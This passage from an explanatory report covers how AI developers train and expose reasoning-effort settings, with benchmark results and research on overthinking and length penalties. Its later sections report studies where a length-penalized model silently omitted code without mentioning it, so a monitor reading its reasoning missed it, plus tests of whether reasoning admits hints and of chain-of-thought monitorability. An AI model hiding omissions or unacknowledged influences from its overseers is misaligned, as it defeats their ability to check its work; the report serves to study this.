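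Length did not rise evenly with effort, however. DeepSeek reports that effort levels from 60 to 80 used less than half of the maximum's tokens while recovering most of its accuracy. If length had grown linearly to 2.5 times its starting value, effort 60 would have used about 68% of the maximum's tokens and effort 80 about 84%. The last step, to 100, made agent tasks 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal improvements. A user who moves from high to max on DeepSeek's service therefore pays for many more tokens but gains little accuracy, except on the hardest problems.

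Accuracy was less predictable when the model worked as an agent. DeepSeek tested it in several scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. The report's main text describes steady improvement with effort on software engineering, but an appendix covering three scaffolds and two benchmarks shows plateaus and dips at intermediate settings in most cases. Output length rose with effort in every case. In one scaffold, raising effort from 25 to 100 improved the score on the programming benchmark DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2%. At maximum effort, scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% across scaffolds, a difference about as large as the gain from raising effort.

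Effort labels cannot be compared between models because each describes effort only relative to the same model's other settings. On the same benchmark, V4.1-Flash at effort 25 scored higher than the 62.7% that DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro at Max. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on far more agent tasks than V4-Pro.

There is less evidence on K3's lower effort settings, because Kimi ran all the benchmarks in its launch announcement at max effort. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested K3 with no reasoning and at low, high and max effort, on the same tasks from four benchmarks. More reasoning did not always raise the success rate. K3 started each task afresh at each setting rather than extending the same attempt, so at higher effort it may also have taken a different and worse approach.

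For Beam, training at varied effort levels seems to have widened the range of useful output lengths. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the model before reinforcement learning with three later versions on DeepSWE. The later versions balanced accuracy and token use better, and their accuracy kept improving up to larger token budgets. Moonshot observed the opposite in models trained under rigid budgets. Beam's results support the idea that varying the effort helps a model keep its ability to use more tokens, though a proper test would need a second Beam trained at one fixed effort level.

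### What the developers disclose

Only DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash report gives a full formula linking effort to the penalty per token, but it omits the constants needed to calculate that penalty. The entries for Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra follow Raschka's account of the developers' reports, and the entry for K3 follows Raschka and codepointer.

| Model | Disclosed | Withheld or unreported |
|---|---|---|
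| DeepSeek-V4 | Separate length penalties and context windows for each mode; distillation from more than ten teachers; the instruction for Max | Form and size of the penalties; which teachers taught which mode |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Formula for the length penalty; comparison within each effort level; the values behind the public settings | All constants, including the maximum deduction; the effort levels used in training |
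| Inkling | Effort from 0 to 1 in the system message; a cost per token that depends on it | Reward formula; token costs; whether fine-tuning examples carried effort values |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Source of the medium-effort examples; share of medium-effort prompts in reinforcement learning; training on truncated reasoning | Raschka gives no formula or size for the length adjustment |
| Kimi K3 | Falling budgets for each problem; nine specialists; a reward of −1 for exceeding the budget on simple verifiable tasks | Neither account gives the size of the budgets or how far Moonshot lowered them |

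## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about effort settings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer effort settings much like those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but they publish far less about how they train models to follow them. All three describe what each setting does. Anthropic also says it trained its models for the different levels, and OpenAI says the same of its 2025 open-weight models. Google says only that it trained its models to reason. None of the documents containing these statements includes a reward formula.

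### OpenAI's effort levels

OpenAI first let developers set o1's reasoning effort in December 2024. In January 2025, o3-mini followed with three levels: low, medium and high. GPT-5 added a minimal level that August. By the time of GPT-5.5, in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide listed six possible values, from none to xhigh, with medium as GPT-5.5's default. OpenAI has since added max above xhigh.

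Although the highest available effort setting has risen, the newest models no longer accept the lowest settings. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.1 Sol accepts neither "none" nor "minimal", and that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". Customers can make these models reason less, but they cannot turn reasoning off.

OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every effort level, so a hard problem at low effort can take more tokens than an easy one at high effort. In its guide, OpenAI describes each level mainly by the work it suits. It recommends `none` for voice applications and classification, on models that still support it, and `low` for drafting and data analysis. It advises developers to use `xhigh` only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

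GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models also have a pro mode, which does more work on each request. Developers choose the mode and the effort level separately, and OpenAI bills all the tokens used to produce the final answer. A request at medium effort can therefore cost considerably more in pro mode than without it.

OpenAI's clearest statement about training is in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says the company trained these two open-weight models from August 2025 to support low, medium and high reasoning. Developers select a level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, and a higher level makes the average chain of thought longer. The passage does not explain whether the models learned the levels from examples, a reward or both.

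The card also says that OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, one of its hosted models. Since o3-mini already had the same three effort levels, this makes it more likely that OpenAI trained its hosted models for effort levels too. But the card does not attribute the effort levels to reinforcement learning, and the *Reasoning models* guide does not discuss training. Raschka's guess that OpenAI combined a length penalty with fine-tuning examples is unconfirmed.

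### Anthropic's move from token budgets to effort

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let developers set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. It added the effort setting with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Effort* guide, developers can use both controls on that model, choosing an effort level for the task and then a budget for the reasoning.

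Anthropic then replaced the budget with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides at each step whether to reason and for how long. Opus 4.6 introduced it in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 dropped fixed budgets two months later. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) argues that the model can answer simple questions quickly and save its reasoning for the steps that benefit from it. Adaptive thinking is always on in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so customers cannot turn reasoning off, though the model can still skip it on an easy request, particularly at low effort.

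Most current Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high, except on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, where it is medium. A customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level therefore goes from high to medium. Anthropic also warns that a given level produces a different amount of reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5.

Anthropic says that effort affects every token the model writes, including tool calls and visible text, and that the setting works even when reasoning is off. At lower effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one tool call and to act without first explaining its plan. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Lydia Hallie writes that effort influences how many files the company's programming agent reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before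 checking in with the user. At low effort, it is more likely to ask the user for context than to use tokens finding it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. At low effort, it might read the file named in the error message, change one line and report back. At high effort, it might also read the other files that use the same function, run the whole test suite and look for a second cause. The extra tokens would go partly to tool calls, and the model would also have to process their output.

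Anthropic's statement that effort governs Claude's tool use is a small clue about how Claude was trained. If the effect is as strong as Anthropic says, training probably covered whole agent tasks as well as the reasoning before an answer, whether through the reward or the examples. By contrast, DeepSeek's formula for V4.1-Flash counts only reasoning tokens, so it does not directly reward the model for making fewer tool calls.

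The claim about visible text is less well supported. In its advice on individual models, Anthropic says that effort "barely changes" the length of Fable 5.2's replies and does not reliably shorten Opus 5's. It recommends asking for shorter replies in the prompt instead. On these models, effort seems to affect mainly reasoning and tool use.

Hallie writes that Claude "was trained to understand how to behave at each effort level" and that it receives the level along with the user's prompt. The *Effort* guide supports this, saying that changing the level for a whole request alters the prompt. Anthropic's servers may then have to reprocess earlier parts of the conversation, a problem similar to one that a user of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complained about. Several newer Claude models avoid this by accepting a new level in a later message.

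She also says that Anthropic pays close attention to overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. This could refer to a length penalty, a choice of shorter examples, or a measurement that staff watch while training runs. Her statement is the closest Anthropic comes in these documents to disclosing an efficiency objective, but it does not establish that the reward included one.

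Anthropic still lets developers give Claude an advisory token budget for the whole of a long agent task. According to Hallie, the model is trained to follow this budget by wrapping up as it nears the limit. Qwen3's thinking budget, by contrast, stops the model's thinking at a limit it isn't told about. Claude also has a hard limit on output tokens, which cuts off a response even if it is unfinished.

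### Google's move from budgets to thinking levels

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes models that set the length of their own reasoning, with an optional thinking budget to keep it within a desired number of tokens. According to the summary of the documentation in *T²PO* (2026), a budget of 0 turns reasoning off on the smaller models, and −1 leaves the length to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to about 32,000 tokens.

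Google does not explain whether Gemini 2.5 adjusts its reasoning to fit its budget or is cut off when the budget runs out. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes an example that looks more like being cut off. With 256 tokens to answer a factual question, Gemini 2.5 Flash began to describe how it would find the figure, ran out of budget and declined to answer. With a larger budget, it finished reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. This is a single case, and it relies on Google's summary of the reasoning because the full text is hidden.

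In November 2025, Google introduced thinking levels for Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presented them as a simpler way to control the model's maximum reasoning depth. Gemini 3 Pro had only low and high, and some later models added minimal and medium. Google's *Gemini thinking* guide lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. Google Cloud describes minimal as the closest possible setting to a thinking budget of zero.

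The same guide lists low, medium and high for the Gemini 2.5 models, although Google released those models before it introduced thinking levels. Google Cloud says the levels simplify configuring thinking budgets, so Google's software may translate "low" into a token budget when a developer sends it to a 2.5 model. If so, the model needed no training to recognize the word. A menu of effort levels is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model was trained to follow them, although Google could have trained Gemini 3 to do so without disclosing it.

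Gemini 4 keeps the thinking levels. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*, reports that Neon, released on 18 November 2026, has four levels. One is xhigh, so the others are presumably low, medium and high. Google had added those three to the Gemini app in October, where they replaced a single option called Extended Thinking, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

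Google's 2025 report says the company used reinforcement learning to teach its models to spend additional computation and reach more accurate answers. Taken literally, that describes an incentive to reason more. The report mentions verifiable rewards and rewards generated by other models, but it does not mention a length term or say that Google trained Gemini to stay within a budget. The table compares what the three companies say.

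| Models | What the setting controls | Training for the setting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Average length of the chain of thought | OpenAI says it trained the models for three levels | No formula |
| GPT-5.5 and later | How much the model reasons | The guide does not discuss it | No formula |
| Claude | Reasoning, tool calls and, less consistently, visible text | Anthropic says it trained the model for each level | No formula; staff watch for overthinking |
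| Gemini 2.5 | A limit on reasoning tokens | Google says only that it trained the models to reason | Verifiable and model-generated rewards; no length term mentioned |
| Gemini 3 | Maximum depth of reasoning | The guides do not say that Google trained for the levels | No formula |

### Scores at different settings

Each company has published results at more than one setting. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI plots accuracy on AIME and GPQA against the average length of the chain of thought and answer. Accuracy rises smoothly from low to high effort. The card also gives scores at each level on a wider set of tests, including these for the larger model.

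| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, without tools (science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench Consensus (health) | 90.6% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

OpenAI says accuracy rises log-linearly with reasoning length on most tasks, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the length, as it did for o1. Health scores hardly changed with effort.

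Effort level affected accuracy less when the model could use tools. Tools raised the AIME score by 22.5 percentage points at low effort but by only 5.4 at high effort, probably because a model that can run code has less need to write out long calculations.

Google plots Gemini 2.5's accuracy on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond against the thinking budget, and reports significantly higher accuracy with larger budgets. Google's horizontal axis shows the tokens the model was allowed to use, whereas OpenAI's shows the tokens its models wrote. If a model usually stops after 10,000 tokens, it will use almost the same number with a budget of 16,000 as with one of 32,000, even though the two budgets appear far apart on Google's chart.

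When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it reported the model's SWE-bench Verified results at two effort levels. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer output tokens. High effort thus scored 4.3 points higher than medium and used a little over twice as many tokens. Hallie's article also contains curves of quality against tokens, but she labels them as illustrations.

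An independent test, *Argo-Bench* (2026), compared effort levels on data-analysis tasks for agents. The table shows some of its average scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no extra-high setting.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |

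The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort level. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved considerably from low to medium, then dropped 0.7 points from medium to high, which is too small a change to show that extra reasoning hurt it. Because the comparison is by effort level rather than by tokens, Gemini may have reasoned longer at high without benefit, or it may have hardly reasoned longer at all.

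### Why a curve cannot reveal the training objective

A curve of accuracy against tokens describes how a finished model behaves, but quite different training methods can produce the same curve. Suppose a model averages 2,000 tokens and 60% accuracy at low effort, and 10,000 tokens and 80% accuracy at high effort. Its developer could have got these results by fine-tuning it on short solutions labelled "low" and long ones labelled "high", without penalizing length. The developer could also have used reinforcement learning with a larger penalty per token at low effort, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash, or distilled a brief model and a long-winded one into a single student.

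A model's accuracy can rise with its thinking budget even if the model was not trained to work within one. Qwen did not train Qwen3 to do so, but the model's accuracy still improved smoothly as the budget grew, because the software interrupted fewer unfinished solutions.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium-effort mode first on gpt-oss-120b's answers and then with its own length adjustment. If OpenAI had used a length penalty to train gpt-oss, Nemotron would have inherited some of that brevity from the examples alone, and measuring its answers would not show how much came from each company's training.

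A per-token penalty inferred from a curve of success rate against tokens describes a model's behaviour, but doesn't show that the model was trained with such a penalty. In the earlier example, the model had an 80% chance of success at 4,000 tokens and 90% at 16,000, so stopping at 4,000 implies a penalty above about 0.008 per thousand tokens. The same calculation works for a model that learned to imitate 4,000-token examples and never had a penalty in its reward.

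Outsiders can detect hard limits more easily, because many responses stop at exactly the same length. That would show that a cutoff applies in use, but not whether the developer also applied one in training. To identify the training objective, they would need the reward itself, or a description of the training examples and any teacher models.

### The reasons the companies give

All three companies present the controls as a way for customers to trade quality against cost and waiting time. Google says the thinking budget lets users "trade off performance with cost", and its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends the low setting for faster responses when a task does not need complex reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card advises users to pick a model size and reasoning level that suit their needs, since longer reasoning makes responses considerably slower and more expensive.

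Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* that Neon takes about 56 seconds to produce its first token at xhigh. That wait may be acceptable for a programming agent left to work alone, but not for a voice assistant. Google also recommends lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small limit on output tokens. It warns that if a response hits that limit during reasoning, the customer may receive nothing and still pay for the tokens. OpenAI's customers face the same risk.

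By mid-2026, businesses and developers had publicly criticized Fable 5 for using so many tokens that they exhausted their budgets or ran up large bills, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* in *Fortune* (Forlini, 2026). The article presents Opus 5's effort setting in the context of these complaints and adds that OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.6 for its economical use of tokens. The complaints may help explain why Anthropic emphasized the setting in July 2026, and perhaps why Opus 5.5 later defaulted to medium. They cannot explain why Anthropic created the setting, because Opus 4.5 already had it in November 2025.

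According to Hallie, Anthropic's default effort level reflects a judgement about how many tokens most people would want Claude to use on a task. She advises users to keep the default for most work and to treat effort as a general preference rather than adjust it for every request.

These explanations come from customer guides and announcements, so it is unsurprising that they discuss bills and delays and not the cost of rollouts. The omission is only weak evidence that training costs played no part in the design.

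Anthropic also cites overthinking, apart from cost, as a reason to avoid max on some tasks. It introduced xhigh with Opus 4.7 partly as an alternative to max, which it calls "more prone to overthinking" and which can use tokens at a runaway rate on long agent tasks. In its *Effort* guide, Anthropic adds that max can cause overthinking on some structured-output tasks and on some that demand less intelligence.

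## Whether shorter reasoning is better reasoning

Anthropic warns customers about overthinking partly because it makes a model less effective, which would matter even if tokens were free. Researchers have documented three ways that reasoning can run too long: the model repeats work without changing its answer, abandons a right answer for a wrong one, or, when it works as an agent, keeps deliberating when an action would settle the question. There is much less evidence that a length penalty fixes the last two, which are the harmful ones, and penalties also change models' behaviour in ways unrelated to cost.

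The earlier counting problem, whose answer is 401, illustrates each case. A model that reaches 401 and then confirms it by two other methods has only repeated itself. A model that reaches 401, then wrongly subtracts the multiples of 15 once instead of twice and changes its answer to 467, has lost a correct answer. A model that has a code tool but spends 2,000 tokens counting by hand has deliberated when it could have run code.

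### Repeated solutions to easy problems

The first detailed study of overthinking was *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024). It examined QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, and a revised version also examined DeepSeek-R1. When asked for 2 plus 3, reasoning models like these used 1,953% more tokens on average than conventional models. One of QwQ's responses contained 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. Later ones included counting objects, checking the sum by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

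The table gives accuracy and average tokens from the same study for the two reasoning models and for the non-reasoning Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary-school problems) | 95.6%, 166 | 96.9%, 742 | 97.1%, 845 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.6%, 220 | 94.8%, 773 | 96.4%, 1,056 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 75.4%, 553 | 93.0%, 2,408 | 96.4%, 2,704 |

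R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on both the easiest and the hardest test. Its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on the easiest and 21 points higher on the hardest, although the two models differ in much more than the number of tokens they use.

When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The remaining tokens were not necessarily wasted. Correct first solutions can be identified only in hindsight, so the model may have to check all of them to correct the few that are wrong. Still, much of the text could be removed. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on shorter versions of its own responses, it used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and kept its accuracy.

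Reasoning can be shortened most on easy problems. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette applied the same length penalty to a 7-billion-parameter model and cut its token use by 83% on GSM8K but only 27% on the harder 2024 AIME, where accuracy fell by about 4 points. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that answered without extended reasoning still scored between 81% and 97% on the easy set, but none scored above about 32% on the hard set.

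Much of what Toggle removed from Kimi K2 Thinking was also redundant checking. Cutting this kind of repetition saves money and shortens the user's wait, but it does not make the answers better.

### Right answers that the model abandons

A model that reaches the right answer and then abandons it would do better to stop sooner, even if tokens were free. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this "harmful overthinking", and use "verbose overthinking" for continued reasoning that leaves a right answer in place. To distinguish the two, the researchers split each chain of thought into steps, cut it off after every step and forced the model to answer. They counted a question as a case of harmful overthinking if the model answered correctly after at least one cut but incorrectly after its complete reasoning.

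Most of the tests used models that reason about images. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, VL-Rethinker, without reasoning, with its complete reasoning, and with its reasoning stopped at the first step that produced a correct answer.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Complete reasoning | Stopped at first correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMCBench | 77.2% | 79.2% | 87.0% |
| MathVista | 70.5% | 73.0% | 84.9% |
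| MMStar | 62.7% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| AI2D | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |

Complete reasoning added at most 2.5 points to these scores, and stopping at the ideal moment would have added another 7 to 14 points. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that current models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time as well as by their ability to reason.

Nobody can stop a model at the ideal moment without knowing the answer, and the method probably overstates how much the model loses by reasoning past that moment. Suppose a model can't decide between two options and keeps switching between them. At one of the cuts it will almost certainly favor the right option, and half the time it will finish on the wrong one. The method counts each of these failures as a right answer lost, although the model never knew the answer. Caldarella and colleagues argue that if lucky guesses explained the effect,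 it should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions as on open-ended ones. They found a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on open-ended ones. But the open-ended questions may have been harder, so it remains unclear how many of the losses were real.

For a developer considering a length penalty, their more important result is that stopping the reasoning early removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but did not reduce the harmful kind. In 4,842 cases they analysed, most reversals came from faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and few from miscalculation. Faulty logic can occur in short reasoning as well as long. However, they did not test training with a length penalty, which is different from early stopping.

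Text-only models showed the same pattern on the AIME and GPQA. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also reports substantial overthinking in six open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, based on 16 answers sampled at each of many points along the reasoning. The amount varied between attempts at the same question, so a single cutoff would come too early for some attempts and too late for others.

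The main result of *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) deserves little weight, although it looks widely applicable. The paper reports on a model distilled from R1 that was forced to reason for up to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and then fell to 54.9%, a difference of about half a problem. The paper also counts 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong after the first 1,000 tokens. Those counts imply a net gain of 111 correct answers, which is impossible with 60 problems and one attempt at each.

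### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They varied the length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural setup, they did not mention length and compared the shorter and longer of five responses to each question.

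The simplest task in "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" is to count fruits. The prompt lists two, such as an apple and an orange, and adds irrelevant statistics or Python code. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with Python ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest when the question contained five mathematical distractions. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the mathematical version, and it improved with more reasoning on the Python version in the setup that controlled reasoning length.

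The chains of thought that Gema and colleagues could read suggest a reason. The models tried to use every detail in the prompt, sometimes considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractions. In a variant, the prompt resembled a famous puzzle such as the Birthday Paradox, but the question was only how many rooms there were, and the answer was 1. Models recognised the puzzle and applied its elaborate solution. Adding distractions often raised accuracy because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

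Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with actual grades (0.73). As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, so the errors came from how it reasoned without such examples, not from length alone.

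Gema and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which the model must work out who occupies which position from a list of clues. In the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for all the models. In the controlled setup, the results were mixed, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew. This difference matters because confusion may cause long responses, rather than the other way around. A model that has made a wrong deduction runs into contradictions and keeps searching, and stopping it early would not give it the right answer. The evidence from the fruit question is stronger because Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups.

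Researchers designed all these tasks to expose a weakness. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher at higher effort on the benchmarks described earlier. So far, researchers have found inverse scaling mainly on simple questions with misleading wording.

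There may still be a best length for each model and problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls with length, because each extra step can introduce an error. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, the chance of avoiding any error is about 90% over ten steps and 60% over fifty. Wu and colleagues also found that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. As training improves a model, the amount of reasoning it once needed may therefore become too much.

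A wrong response can also be long because the model switches approaches too readily. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 often dropped promising approaches to hard mathematics problems too early, and switched approaches more often in wrong responses than in correct ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* quotes figures of 225% more tokens and 418% more switches in wrong responses. A length penalty would discourage such responses but would not teach the model which approach to stay with.

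There is little direct evidence that a penalty raises accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that a penalty for overthinking raised a model's best score from 76.5% to 77.1%. The gain is small, and the model's best reasoning was about 35 to 40 tokens long, a tiny fraction of what the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot write.

### Deliberation in place of action

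An agent can often check something directly instead of reasoning about it further. To find out why a test fails, for example, it can run the test and read the error message rather than reason at length about what the program would probably print. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues, which found that models working on software engineering tasks tended to simulate the environment internally rather than interact with it. Some became stuck in analysis, some took what the summary calls rogue actions, and some gave up too early.

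In these cases, making a model more efficient could also make it better, depending on what the developer penalizes. V4.1-Flash's length penalty covers only reasoning tokens, so an agent trained with it could lower its penalty by running a test instead of reasoning about the result. Anthropic's setting also discourages tool calls, so it may leave the agent deliberating less but with no better information. Agents can also act too soon, as Qwen's warning about low effort implies.

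### Shortcuts after training with a length penalty

A model can write less by cutting waste or by changing how it does the task. Arora and Zanette counted words associated with verification, backtracking and exploring other methods in their 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500. With the strongest length penalty, the average count per response fell from 4.6 to 1.2 for verification, from 19.1 to 6.4 for backtracking and from 6.3 to 2.1 for exploration. Shorter responses would contain fewer of these words anyway, so one cannot tell from the counts whether the missing checks were useful.

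Two researchers looked for such side effects in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems with the reward that Arora and Zanette had used:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × s)

A correct answer scores 1 − αs, where α sets the strength of the length penalty and s rises from 0 towards 1 as the response gets longer relative to the other correct responses to the same problem. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing from a short wrong answer. With α at 0.4, even the longest correct answer scores at least 0.6. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not fall after training with this reward.

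In the next test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant". Before the training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84% afterwards, and in half of its failures it had judged the text one paragraph at a time and reported no errors. A prompt that asked for step-by-step work brought back the word-by-word method, so the training had made the model less likely to use that method without removing its ability to do so.

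With 100 attempts at each stage, a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The comparison is also only between the model before and after training. The researchers do not report the spelling score of a model given the same mathematics training without the penalty, so the mathematics training, rather than the penalty, may have caused some of the drop.

A subtler shortcut appeared in a programming task that required moving one method out of a class and returning the complete revised code. The version of Qwen3-4B whose reasoning had been shortened most made the requested change but often left out the unchanged methods that came after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model had evidently learned to skip text that seemed unimportant. Its chain of thought did not mention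 the omission, and a second language model that read the reasoning could not detect it.

Most other changes were mild. On requests involving fraud or deception, the trained models gave curt refusals more often and explained ones less often, but their overall refusal rate changed only slightly. Their answers to ordinary chat messages were about as accurate, coherent and polite as before.

### Whether the model acknowledges a hint

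A chain of thought is more useful to people who supervise a model if it mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

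Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 questions and searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" or "professor". Before their training, 62% of the answers that switched to the hint had reasoning that contained such a word. The share was 58% after training with the weakest penalty and between 48% and 52% with the three stronger ones. For a comparable model that does not reason at length, it was 30%. They concluded that shorter reasoning was generally less faithful, but still more faithful than an ordinary model's.

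The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite. In their tests, the more a penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. They used a stricter definition of acknowledgement, counting it only when a language model judged that the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The table applies both measures to four invented examples in which the model's final answer is D.

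| What the chain of thought contains | Word search | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hint | No | No |
| "The professor says D, but I should work it out myself" | Yes | No |
| "The professor says D, so I will go with D" | Yes | Yes |
| "An expert favours D, so I will go with D" | No | Yes |

The second example matters most because the word search counts it as candid, even though the model's changed answer contradicts its claim of independence. If a length penalty removes many such remarks and adds a smaller number of open admissions, the first measure falls while the second rises.

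The difference in measurement seems to explain the disagreement. The researchers applied both methods to the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. Searching for words reproduced the published results to within the margin of error for all but one model, while the judge's score rose with the strength of the penalty. The rates also depended heavily on where the hint appeared in the prompt, so no single percentage describes how candid a model is.

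Shorter responses might be more candid simply because they leave less room for an invented justification. The researchers tested this by comparing responses of the same length from before and after training, and the trained model still acknowledged the hint more often. For Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty, the shift towards shorter responses left about 59% of the increase unexplained. When asked afterwards whether the hint had been a significant influence, the trained model was also more likely to answer yes, even when shown the original model's reasoning instead of its own. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the increase.

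### What a reader can learn from shorter reasoning

Developers increasingly use one model to read another's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have warned that training models to reason more briefly could remove the passages such a monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. ThinkPrune cuts off rollouts at a fixed limit. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for going over or under it, whether or not the answer is right. The third is the length reward Moonshot used for Kimi k1.5.

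They measured two things. The first, which they call faithfulness, is how well the reasoning on one question helps another model predict the answers to similar questions:

faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the 30 points available, or 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. In these three examples, the loss of faithfulness did not simply follow the reduction in length.

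| Model and method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, k1.5's length reward | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, k1.5's length reward | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

In most cases where faithfulness fell, more than half of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers yes in six attempts out of ten, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation.

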